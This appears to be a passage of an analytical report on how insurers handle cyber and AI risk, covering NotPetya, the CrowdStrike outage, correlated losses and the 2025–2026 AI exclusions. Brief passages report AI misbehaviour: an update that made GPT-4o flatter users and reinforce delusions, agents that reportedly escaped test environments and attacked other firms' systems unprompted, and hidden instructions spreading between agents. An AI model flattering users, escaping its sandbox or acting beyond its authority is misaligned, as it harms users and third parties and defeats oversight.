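Insurers covered cyber losses for years without charging for them, and NotPetya then led to about $3 billion in claims. Insurers and their customers went to court over old policy wording. Lloyd's required insurers in its market to state whether their policies covered cyber losses, and much of the cover moved to separate policies that exclude the largest losses from state-backed attacks.

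Lloyd's issued its first order before any court had ruled on NotPetya. The first model exclusions are dated 25 November 2021, 11 days before Merck's first court victory. Insurers seem to have acted more because of the size of the losses, and the fear of larger ones, than because of defeat in court.

The change gave insurers a reason to look at security, because they now named and priced cyber cover separately. But it also excluded some of the losses that would have given them the strongest reason to do so.

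AI may be at the start of the same sequence. Trout and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, falls under silent cover. They want Lloyd's or the British supervisor to set a deadline for insurers to end it. Insurers have already begun to write exclusions for AI. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an outside company's model, because three companies supply more than 80 per cent of deployments. If insurers take that advice, deployers will bear those losses unless they can recover them from the developer.

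### A state-linked attack that uses a commercial model

Suppose a group linked to a foreign intelligence service opens accounts with an AI developer. It uses the developer's model to find a flaw in a popular backup program and write malware that exploits it. The malware wipes data at 5,000 firms in the United States and Canada. The firms lose an average of $1 million each, or $5 billion in all. Hospitals and card payments across the United States stop working for several days. Neither country is at war.

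Each victim's insurer has to decide for itself whether a state was responsible. Statements by the American government would help, but would not bind insurers or courts. Some insurers might therefore pay claims while others refuse claims from the same attack.

The developer may hold the best evidence of who was behind an attack, since its records could show who opened the accounts, how they paid and what they asked the model to do. But it would have its own interest in the finding. If its liability policy excludes state-backed attacks, proof that a state was responsible could leave it without cover. If the policy has no such exclusion, the same proof might help the developer in court, because failing to stop an intelligence service looks less negligent than failing to stop an amateur. An insurer could reduce this problem by requiring the developer, before any attack, to preserve its records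 and give an independent investigator access to them.

If a state did direct the group, the failure of hospitals and payments probably makes the United States an impacted state. A bakery in Ohio with exclusion No. 4 in its policy would then have no cover for its wiped computers, even though a bakery is not an essential service. A bakery in Ontario with the same policy would be covered. If their policies had exclusion No. 3 instead, neither bakery would be covered.

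Whether the exclusion also applies to the developer's liability insurance depends on the policy. The model wordings exclude "liability" as well as damage, so they would apply if the developer's cover for claims by outsiders were part of a cyber policy. But the 2022 rules do not cover every policy that might pay for a cyberattack. Lloyd's guidance classifies a policy by its main type of risk if it includes cyber only as an add-on or fails to exclude it. A general liability policy could therefore still have an old war exclusion, and a court that followed the Merck decision might well refuse to apply that exclusion. A developer could also buy its policy outside Lloyd's.

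No. 4 would give the developer less cover than it gives the victims. Its exception protects computers used by "the insured or its third party service providers" outside the impacted state. The developer and its suppliers don't use the Ontario bakery's computers, so the wording, read literally, leaves the developer uninsured for the bakery's claim against it, although the bakery's own insurer has to pay. The developer could answer that courts read exclusions narrowly, but the drafters seem to have had victims in mind, not a company whose product the attackers used.

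The exclusion would also reduce what the developer's insurer gains from safeguards. Suppose the insurer expects criminals using the model to cause a $50 million claim with a 4 per cent chance each year, and a state-backed attack to cause a $100 million claim with a 1 per cent chance. Closer monitoring of accounts would halve both chances and cost the developer $1.2 million a year. If the policy covers both kinds of attack, monitoring saves the insurer $1.5 million a year, so it can cut the premium by enough to cover the developer's cost. If the policy excludes state-backed attacks, monitoring saves the insurer only $1 million a year, which is less than the monitoring costs.

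The developer then bears the state-backed risk itself. If it can afford a $100 million loss, monitoring saves it another $500,000 a year and is still worth paying for. If it has only $20 million to lose, the extra saving is $100,000, which brings the total to $1.1 million, and the developer goes without monitoring.

An insurer's interest in stopping ordinary criminals will often be reason enough to insist on safeguards, because nobody knows in advance whether a criminal or a state is behind a suspicious account. That interest will matter least for safeguards aimed mainly at governments, such as protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service. These safeguards are expensive, and an insurer that has excluded state-backed attacks gains little by insisting on them. After an attack, it would have a strong reason to pay investigators to prove that a state was involved, because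 proof could save it $100 million.

An insurer has more reason to monitor the developer if its exclusion might not hold up in court. If the insurer thinks a court is as likely to reject the exclusion as to apply it, monitoring saves it another $250,000 a year on average. The total saving is then $1.25 million, enough to make monitoring worth paying for again. But that doubt also leads to years of litigation like Merck's. A lower payout limit would give the insurer the same incentive without the doubt. No. 2 uses one for smaller state-backed attacks, and if the developer's policy paid up to $50 million for the largest ones, monitoring would again save the insurer $1.25 million a year.

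## The CrowdStrike outage: one supplier's failure, many claims

The exclusions that insurers wrote after NotPetya depend on who carried out an attack. On 19 July 2024, companies around the world lost the use of their computers because of a mistake by CrowdStrike, a security supplier they shared, rather than an attack.

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. The company often sends Falcon new instructions, which most customers' computers install automatically. The update sent that morning supplied 21 input fields, but Falcon expected 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Falcon read beyond the memory set aside for the data, and Windows crashed.

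CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and had replaced it by 05:27, according to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

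### Why insurers paid so little

Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. According to its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), six airlines lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million between them. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million.

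Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the $5.4 billion, whereas insurers had borne about a third of the damage from NotPetya. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. All three estimates date from the first two weeks after the outage. A year later, people in the industry described the effect on insurers' finances as negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

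Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) gives several reasons. One is that cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered by then. For example, a company that loses $100,000 an hour and is offline for ten hours loses $1 million. If its policy pays only for the time after the first eight hours, it collects $200,000.

Many policies also cover accidental failures only as an optional extra, often with a lower limit. Because the outage was an accident, companies avoided some of the largest costs of an attack, such as paying a ransom or notifying customers about stolen data. Parametrix adds that large companies had high retentions and low limits relative to what an outage could cost them.

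Much of this was luck. CrowdStrike found the fault quickly, and 90 per cent of the affected systems were working again about 19 hours later, according to data cited in CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage*. An attacker sending out the same kind of update would have tried to make the damage harder to repair.

### The insurers had recommended the product

Six weeks before the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) announced that AXA XL, Beazley, Coalition and other insurers would offer its Falcon software to their policyholders at preferred rates. The offer made sense for each policyholder, since Marsh McLennan had linked this type of software to fewer incidents, but everyone who accepted it came to depend on the same supplier.

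CyberCube points out that the companies hit by the outage would have looked like good risks to an underwriter, partly because they installed security updates automatically. An insurer could ask customers to test each update first, but that would leave them exposed for longer to the attacks the update was meant to stop. It is hard to say, even in hindsight, whether insurers should have asked for testing or automatic installation.

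The insurers with the most at stake had no contract with CrowdStrike that let them demand better testing. CrowdStrike's own insurers did, but they had little to lose. Guy Carpenter gives CyberCube's loss estimate with and without CrowdStrike's own policies, and the two differ by only about $30 million to $100 million.

### Why pooling fails

Insurers pool the risks of many customers. They can't predict which customers will have a loss, but with enough customers they can predict the total fairly well, as long as the losses are independent of one another.

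Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects 100 claims, or $1 billion. The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from that average:

> standard deviation of total claims = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of policies and σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy, which is $10 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $995,000. The correlation between the losses on any two policies, ρ, is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

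With no correlation, the standard deviation of total claims is about $100 million, a tenth of expected claims. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about $3.15 billion, more than three times expected claims. If the insurer had a hundred times as many policies, the standard deviation would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent of expected claims with no correlation, but would stay at about 315 per cent with a correlation of 0.1.

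How much capital the insurer needs depends on how large its claims are in its worst years. Suppose the correlation comes entirely from a shared failure that happens in one year out of 100. The insurer charges premiums that cover only its average claims of $1 billion, and wants enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total claims | Customers who claim in the year of the shared failure | Capital needed on top of premiums |
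|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | No shared failure | $270 million |
| 0.001 | $330 million | 4% | $3.1 billion |
| 0.01 | $1 billion | 11% | $9.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $3.15 billion | 32% | $31 billion |

Investors want a return on the capital they provide. At 10 per cent a year, that return adds $2,700 to the price of each policy in the first row and about $310,000 in the last, for a policy whose average claims cost is $100,000. Few customers would pay that much. The insurer could cut the policy limit to $1 million, which would reduce the capital to about $3.1 billion, but it would then have much less reason to care how safe its customers are.

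The cyber market today is probably far from the last row, where claims in the bad year are 32 times the average. In the row for 0.001, they are about four times the average. In CyberCube's model, claims in a 1-in-200-year event could reach 234 per cent of annual premiums, or about $35 billion. Low limits and exclusions help to keep the real figure down.

Reinsurance helps an insurer whose losses are unusual, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers receives claims from all of them after a shared failure. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism and nuclear risk, for which governments have had to provide backstops.

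An insurer can also spread its customers across suppliers. In the last row, a shared failure brings claims of about $32 billion. If the customers were divided equally among three suppliers, each failing independently with the same 1-in-100 chance, one failure would bring about $11 billion. With ten suppliers, it would bring about $4 billion, though there would be a higher chance of at least one supplier failing.

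### From one supplier to three

The market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on, looks more like the case with three suppliers. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 per cent of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

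The closest parallel in AI to the CrowdStrike outage is a faulty model update. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Any product built on that version could have had the same problem.

A model can also become unavailable. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available for three days in June 2026 before the American government forced its withdrawal. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. A company that had rebuilt its customer service around such a model could lose business even though the model worked perfectly.

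Some failures could affect several providers. Researchers have shown that malicious instructions hidden in text can spread from one AI agent to the next, and have found methods that defeat the safeguards of many models at once. Agents from different providers also rely on the same cloud companies and the same software to connect to other programs. Trout and colleagues write that attacks on weaknesses common to the whole technology have so far been demonstrations and have not caused a major loss. A court could also cause losses for many deployers at once, without any technical fault, by making them liable for something they had all been doing.

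A flawed model could be worse for insurers than a crashed computer because the fault may go unnoticed for much longer. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, whereas a faulty agent may keep producing wrong results that look plausible. Suppose an update makes a model misread one type of income document, and 500 lenders use it for two months before anybody notices. The provider can restore the old version in an hour, but the lenders have already turned down good borrowers and lent to bad ones. If borrowers sued, the waiting periods that protected insurers in July 2024 would not help, because liability policies do not normally have them.

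### What insurers have modelled

In spring 2025, Guy Carpenter's analysts told a meeting of actuaries in Toronto that the main modelling firms, CyberCube and its competitor Cyence, did not yet see AI as a serious single point of failure. They said both firms thought companies did not use AI widely enough or depend on it for enough of their revenue. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports the discussion.

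That summer the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members, nearly all of them underwriters, to score a range of AI losses, including business lost when an AI malfunction takes systems down. The scores reflect what underwriters believed, based on little data.

By 2026 opinion had shifted. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker warned that flaws in popular models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that existing methods model this poorly. CyberCube called on modellers to start including AI, and Laux and colleagues name AI as a single point of failure in their report. They sort AI losses into six families, one of which covers supply chain failures. The list is useful for an insurer checking its policies, but they do not estimate how likely each event is or what it would cost.

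An insurer needs those estimates to set its capital. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to produce scenarios that define each event and estimate the largest probable loss, the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, and the capital it would use up. Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge have done this for cyberattacks. Until someone does it for AI, insurers are relying on coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars and on exclusions, including some for large outages at model providers.

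### Would AI losses really be correlated?

There are good reasons to think the danger is smaller than these warnings suggest. Companies use the same model for very different things, so a flaw that leads a hospital to give the wrong dose may not harm an advertising agency. Trout and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, note that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, that most companies building AI products keep a backup from another provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly.

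Guy Carpenter estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected fewer than 1 per cent of companies with cyber insurance, although CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 corporate customers. Nearly 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 were customers, but the outage affected only a quarter of the 500.

Switching models works best when a model stops responding, because the customer knows it has to switch. It helps little with wrong answers that nobody has noticed. Different models may also make the same mistakes. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports the concern that developers make their models more alike by training them to do well on the same tests.

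Differences between customers and the ability to switch probably make AI losses much less correlated than in the worst forecasts, but the losses would have to be almost independent before an insurer could treat them like house fires. As the table shows, reducing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the capital by nine tenths, but the insurer still needs more than ten times as much as it would for unrelated losses.

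Insurers could resolve much of this uncertainty before a disaster if they knew what share of their customers relies on each model, and for which tasks. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks such figures systematically. Laux and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the limits of outside scans, which can show that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for.

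Researchers could also measure how often different models fail on the same task. Suppose two models each misread 2 per cent of loan documents. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same document about once in 2,500 documents. If tests show that both misread the same document once in 100, a lender that switches from one model to the other will still misread half of the documents it misread before.

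An insurer could easily test a customer's backup by asking it to turn off its main model for an afternoon and seeing whether the business keeps running. After a real outage, the insurer could count how many of the provider's customers lost money and how quickly the others switched to a backup. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a poor test of backups because few companies can have come to depend on the model in three days.

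Model providers hold some of the most useful data, because they can see which companies use each model and how heavily. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with the providers to get it. Insurers would then rely on the providers' own records to judge how much damage a failure by those providers could do.

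## The AI exclusions filed in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance written before 2026 covers losses from AI by default, because it neither names nor excludes them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers clearly did not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

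Their customers seem to rely on this cover. For the Geneva Association report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 60 per cent of those at medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies covered generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

Insurers began to withdraw the cover in 2025, before AI had caused them losses like those from NotPetya.

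### Verisk's three endorsements

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability policies are based on. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes them as extra tools for underwriters, released in the same batch as new wordings on assault and human trafficking.

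A standard general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and disparaging a competitor's goods. Verisk's three exclusions remove different parts of this cover, according to the company's summaries in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

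The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes both Coverage A and Coverage B for any harm arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B. CG 35 08 is for companies that insure their products and completed work separately, and it removes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from that cover.

All three exclusions define generative AI as a system or model that learns from data "with the ability to create content or responses". Verisk based this definition on ones from government sources and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. The word "responses" could make the definition very broad. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that passes thousands of defective parts on a production line. Most engineers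 would not call that system generative, but an insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response.

The words "arising out of" are also broad. Many American courts read them as requiring only a loose causal connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes an example from Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. In it, a contractor uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to an accident, Levin says, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

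### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions), and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefits. These policies mostly pay for financial losses, so Berkley's exclusion and Verisk's apply to largely separate claims, and a company could have both exclusions across its policies.

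Berkley's exclusion applies to claims that result from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording. The exclusion is broader than Verisk's because it is not limited to generative AI, an allegation is enough to trigger it, and it applies even if the person using or developing the AI has no connection to the policyholder.

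The exclusion then lists examples, which include a company's own policies and procedures on AI, products or services that incorporate AI, and a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else made with AI. In the last case, a criminal might use AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuade the finance department to send $5 million abroad. If shareholders then sued the directors for having poor controls, the exclusion could leave the directors without cover, even though the company never used AI.

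### One chatbot, three lawsuits

Suppose a ladder maker puts a chatbot built on a frontier developer's model on its website. The chatbot tells a customer that a ladder will hold 180 kilograms, when its limit is 120. The ladder collapses and the customer sues for $2 million. The chatbot also falsely tells people that a rival's ladder is under recall, and the rival sues for $1 million. Shareholders then sue the directors for $3 million for releasing the chatbot without testing it.

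The company has general liability insurance and directors' and officers' insurance, with limits high enough to pay all three claims. In the CG 35 08 column, it has bought its products cover separately. No other exclusion applies.

| Lawsuit | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 | Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured customer, $2 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
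| Rival, $1 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Shareholders, $3 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The company would pay all $6 million itself if one policy carried CG 40 47 and the other carried Berkley's exclusion. It probably wouldn't qualify for the professional liability insurance sold to technology companies. The law firm Honigman points out that this cover is for businesses that sell technology services, and the ladder maker only uses someone else's chatbot to serve its customers.

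The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion matters if a lawsuit wrongly blames AI. Suppose an employee typed the bad advice without using AI. Under CG 40 47, the insurer should pay the damages because the injury did not arise out of generative AI. It might still refuse at first to defend the company, because an insurer's duty to defend depends largely on what the lawsuit alleges. Under Berkley's wording, the shareholders' mistaken allegation would be enough to remove the directors' cover.

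The exclusions are harder to apply when an injury has more than one cause. Suppose the factory printed the wrong limit on the ladder's label and the chatbot repeated it. The insurer would say that the injury arose out of AI, and the company would blame the label. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, expects many cases like this. Where AI is a new form of an old danger, he says, it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes, so excluding it will lead to disputes (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in this argument, but the label example suggests Studer is right. As of July 2026, no leading court case had shown how judges would read the exclusions.

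### What the wordings mean for AI agents

Verisk's endorsements define generative AI, and the summaries it gave in July 2026 do not mention agents. An agent built on a language model probably still falls within the definition. If the ladder company's warehouse agent sends a forklift the wrong command and injures a worker from another firm, the command is text or code that the model created. The company could argue that the injury was caused by the forklift's movement, which is not "content", but this argument looks weak against wording as broad as "arising out of".

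Most of the harm agents do will probably be financial, such as lost data or an interrupted business. General liability insurance usually does not cover such losses, so even a new Verisk form for agents would leave many disputes to cyber and professional liability policies. Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instruction. Agents can also do damage with access their owners gave them. Cyber policies often cover a loss only if the access was unauthorised, so an insurer might refuse to pay in these cases.

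### Filed, approved and in force

State-licensed insurers generally have to file new policy wording with the state's regulator. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The other requests may have been pending rather than rejected.

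Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 (58 per cent) were already in force. Supporting filings peaked at 413 in February.

Each of the 2,369 records is for a filing in one state, though the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, treats them as policies. An insurer that files one exclusion in every state creates about 50 records, so about 47 such insurers would account for the whole count. A filing in force allows the insurer to add the exclusion to its policies, but the insurer might add it to every policy it sells or to none.

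Nobody has published the number of policies that contain an AI exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Counts of filings also miss surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks and generally do not have to file their wording.

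A CSIS grid compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Jia and colleagues adapted the grid from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, so it cannot show the effect of exclusions that insurers filed in 2025. Many of the gaps it marks also have nothing to do with AI. Employment insurance, for example, has never paid for patent infringement.

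### Why insurers say AI is hard to insure

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | What insurers need | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a fairly predictable way | Hard to judge, because nobody tests many of these systems systematically |
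| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | **Fails:** faulty code or a long-lasting error could do damage across the economy |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | **Fails:** a single incident can bring large fines or lawsuits |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate how often they happen | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | **Fails:** insurers struggle to verify the risk or how a business manages it |
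| Adequate premiums | A price that pays for losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which may exclude small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits that customers find acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

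Jia and colleagues single out these three failures in their summary. CSIS lists the same three in one part of its paper but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. Jia and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and meant for discussion.

The worry about the maximum loss is well founded, because one flawed model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

The evidence on average loss is weaker, because CSIS's examples involve different kinds of loss. CSIS argues that one kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, has cost from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada paid over its chatbot's mistake, to $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. But Anthropic's case was about its use of books, not false content. Another of CSIS's examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by criminals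 using deepfakes. An insurer would be wrong to average these losses with those from a chatbot's bad advice.

Insurers could do more to reduce the information asymmetry between themselves and their customers, who know more about how they use AI. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which found that underwriters collected little data on this use. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers require model audits, certificates from outside specialists and incident reports. These measures would cost money, whereas an exclusion costs the insurer very little unless customers leave.

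Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that an underwriter who could not exclude one uncertain risk might refuse the customer altogether. This is a good argument for many small companies, since a roofer whose policy has the CG 40 47 exclusion, for example, is still covered for dropped tiles.

Insurers also point to lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 per cent in 2025 alone. The growth started from a small base. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that most of the suits concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law, gives the example of shareholders who accuse the data company Innodata of misleading them about its AI.

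Berkley's exclusion is aimed at policies that might have to pay for suits like these. Verisk's exclusion of bodily injury looks more like a precaution. In October 2026 Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described AI claims to date as "very limited".

### Does an exclusion make anyone more careful?

Suppose the ladder company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $2 million injury claim because of its chatbot, an average loss of $40,000 a year. For $15,000 a year it could hire someone to test the chatbot's safety advice, which would halve the chance. Under silent cover the company pays the same premium whether it tests or not, so testing only costs it money. Once the insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion, the company bears the loss itself. Testing then reduces its average loss by $20,000 a year, more than the tester's fee, so it hires the tester.

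In this case the exclusion makes the company more careful by removing the moral hazard that silent cover had created. It also doesn't end any inspections, because the insurer never inspected the company.

A company that is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it might owe, would not test its products. If the ladder company had only $500,000, testing would save it just $5,000 a year, and the injured customer would get at most $500,000 of the $2 million. An insurer that covered the claim could require testing, but an insurer that excluded it would have no reason to.

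The ladder company might also try to pass the risk to the developer whose model it uses. OpenAI's standard business terms, quoted by CSIS, cap its liability to each customer at the amount that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the ladder company pays $50,000 a year under such terms, it can recover at most $50,000 of a $2 million claim.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already agree to protect business customers against some intellectual property claims, which suggests that providers will accept liability when enough customers want it. But according to CSIS, even large companies regularly accept terms from AI providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few AI providers. The injured customer could try to sue the developer directly, since the contract between the ladder company and the developer does not bind the customer. A direct suit would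 put more pressure on the developer than anything the ladder company could negotiate.

Deployers could also switch to a safer model, if they knew which was safer. The ladder company has one chatbot and might see one serious failure in 50 years. An insurer with 1,000 similar customers would expect about 20 claims a year, and might notice that most came from the same model. It could then charge customers more for using that model, which would give the developer a commercial reason to fix it. If every insurer excludes AI, none will collect data from these claims, so the shortage of data that insurers give as a reason for excluding AI will last longer.

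### Withdrawal, or the start of a market?

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America and are "regulating by withdrawal". In its view, they used to discipline new technologies by making cover conditional on measures such as a safety programme. With AI, a growing number are obtaining the right to refuse cover whatever precautions the customer takes. CSIS fears that many businesses will treat an uninsurable use of AI as if it were illegal. It wants the government to license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI, so that insurers have a basis for setting prices.

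An exclusion is a crude way to regulate, because CG 40 47 applies equally to a chatbot its owner has tested for months and one nobody has tested. But there is little sign yet that the exclusions are stopping companies from using AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 contractors by the software company ServiceTitan, 38 per cent said AI had measurably affected their business, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Many of the contractors may not have known about the exclusions, and some may not have renewed their policies since January.

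Competition may also limit how broadly insurers exclude AI. McMullin expects some to hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, and others to charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than two thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for generative AI cover, though the researchers call this surprisingly high and advise caution. Demand was strongest among companies that had already had severe failures, which suggests a risk of adverse selection.

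Abraham and Sharkey think fears about insurability are exaggerated, and they expect policies that name AI to grow as cyber insurance did. They recommend dividing AI liability into separate categories, so that problems with one do not make the others look uninsurable. The ladder case supports them, because insurers know what a fall from a ladder costs, and the cost is the same whether the bad advice came from a chatbot or a leaflet. On this view, bodily injury should be among the easier AI risks to insure, at least where a single error cannot injure thousands of people, but it is one of the first things that CG 40 47 removes from coverage.

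The comparison with cyber insurance is imperfect, because businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard policies. Rosanes reports that state-licensed insurers offered no comparable replacement for AI as of August 2026. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but CSIS puts their limits at no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about where the market is heading for ordinary deployers, since customers want the cover and many of the losses are familiar. The market could take years to get there, and insurers will have little reason to examine their customers' AI until they sell policies that explicitly cover it.

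The gap in coverage is much wider for a frontier developer. A general liability policy with CG 40 47 would still cover a visitor's fall in the lobby, but almost no harm caused by the developer's models. The developer therefore has to find an insurer willing to cover AI explicitly, or bear the risk itself.

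## How much insurance OpenAI and Anthropic have

Little is public about how much insurance frontier developers carry. The best-known figure comes from *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, Financial Times, 2025), which cites people familiar with OpenAI's policy as saying it had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person said the figure was significantly lower, according to Insurance Journal, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in lawsuits. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300 million was only 0.5% of that.

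Several insurers probably share OpenAI's $300 million of cover. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so it would take at least six of them to reach that total. Brokers usually arrange such cover in layers, and one lead insurer does most of the underwriting. The insurer that examines OpenAI most closely may therefore bear only a small part of the loss if it misjudges the risk.

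Anthropic's largest known settlement is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to end a copyright lawsuit over books. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the deal in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). CSIS describes Anthropic as paying the settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance did not cover the full amount, so insurers may have paid part of it.

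In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to disclose business risks to investors. Anthropic wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company added that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic doubted insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

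Companies list almost every conceivable danger in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate. But it is consistent with what Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker OpenAI uses, told the Financial Times about the insurance industry. He said insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

### Which policies might pay

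A large company buys several policies, each for a different kind of claim. It negotiates much of the wording, but the usual terms leave a frontier developer with gaps:

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | Likely gaps for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
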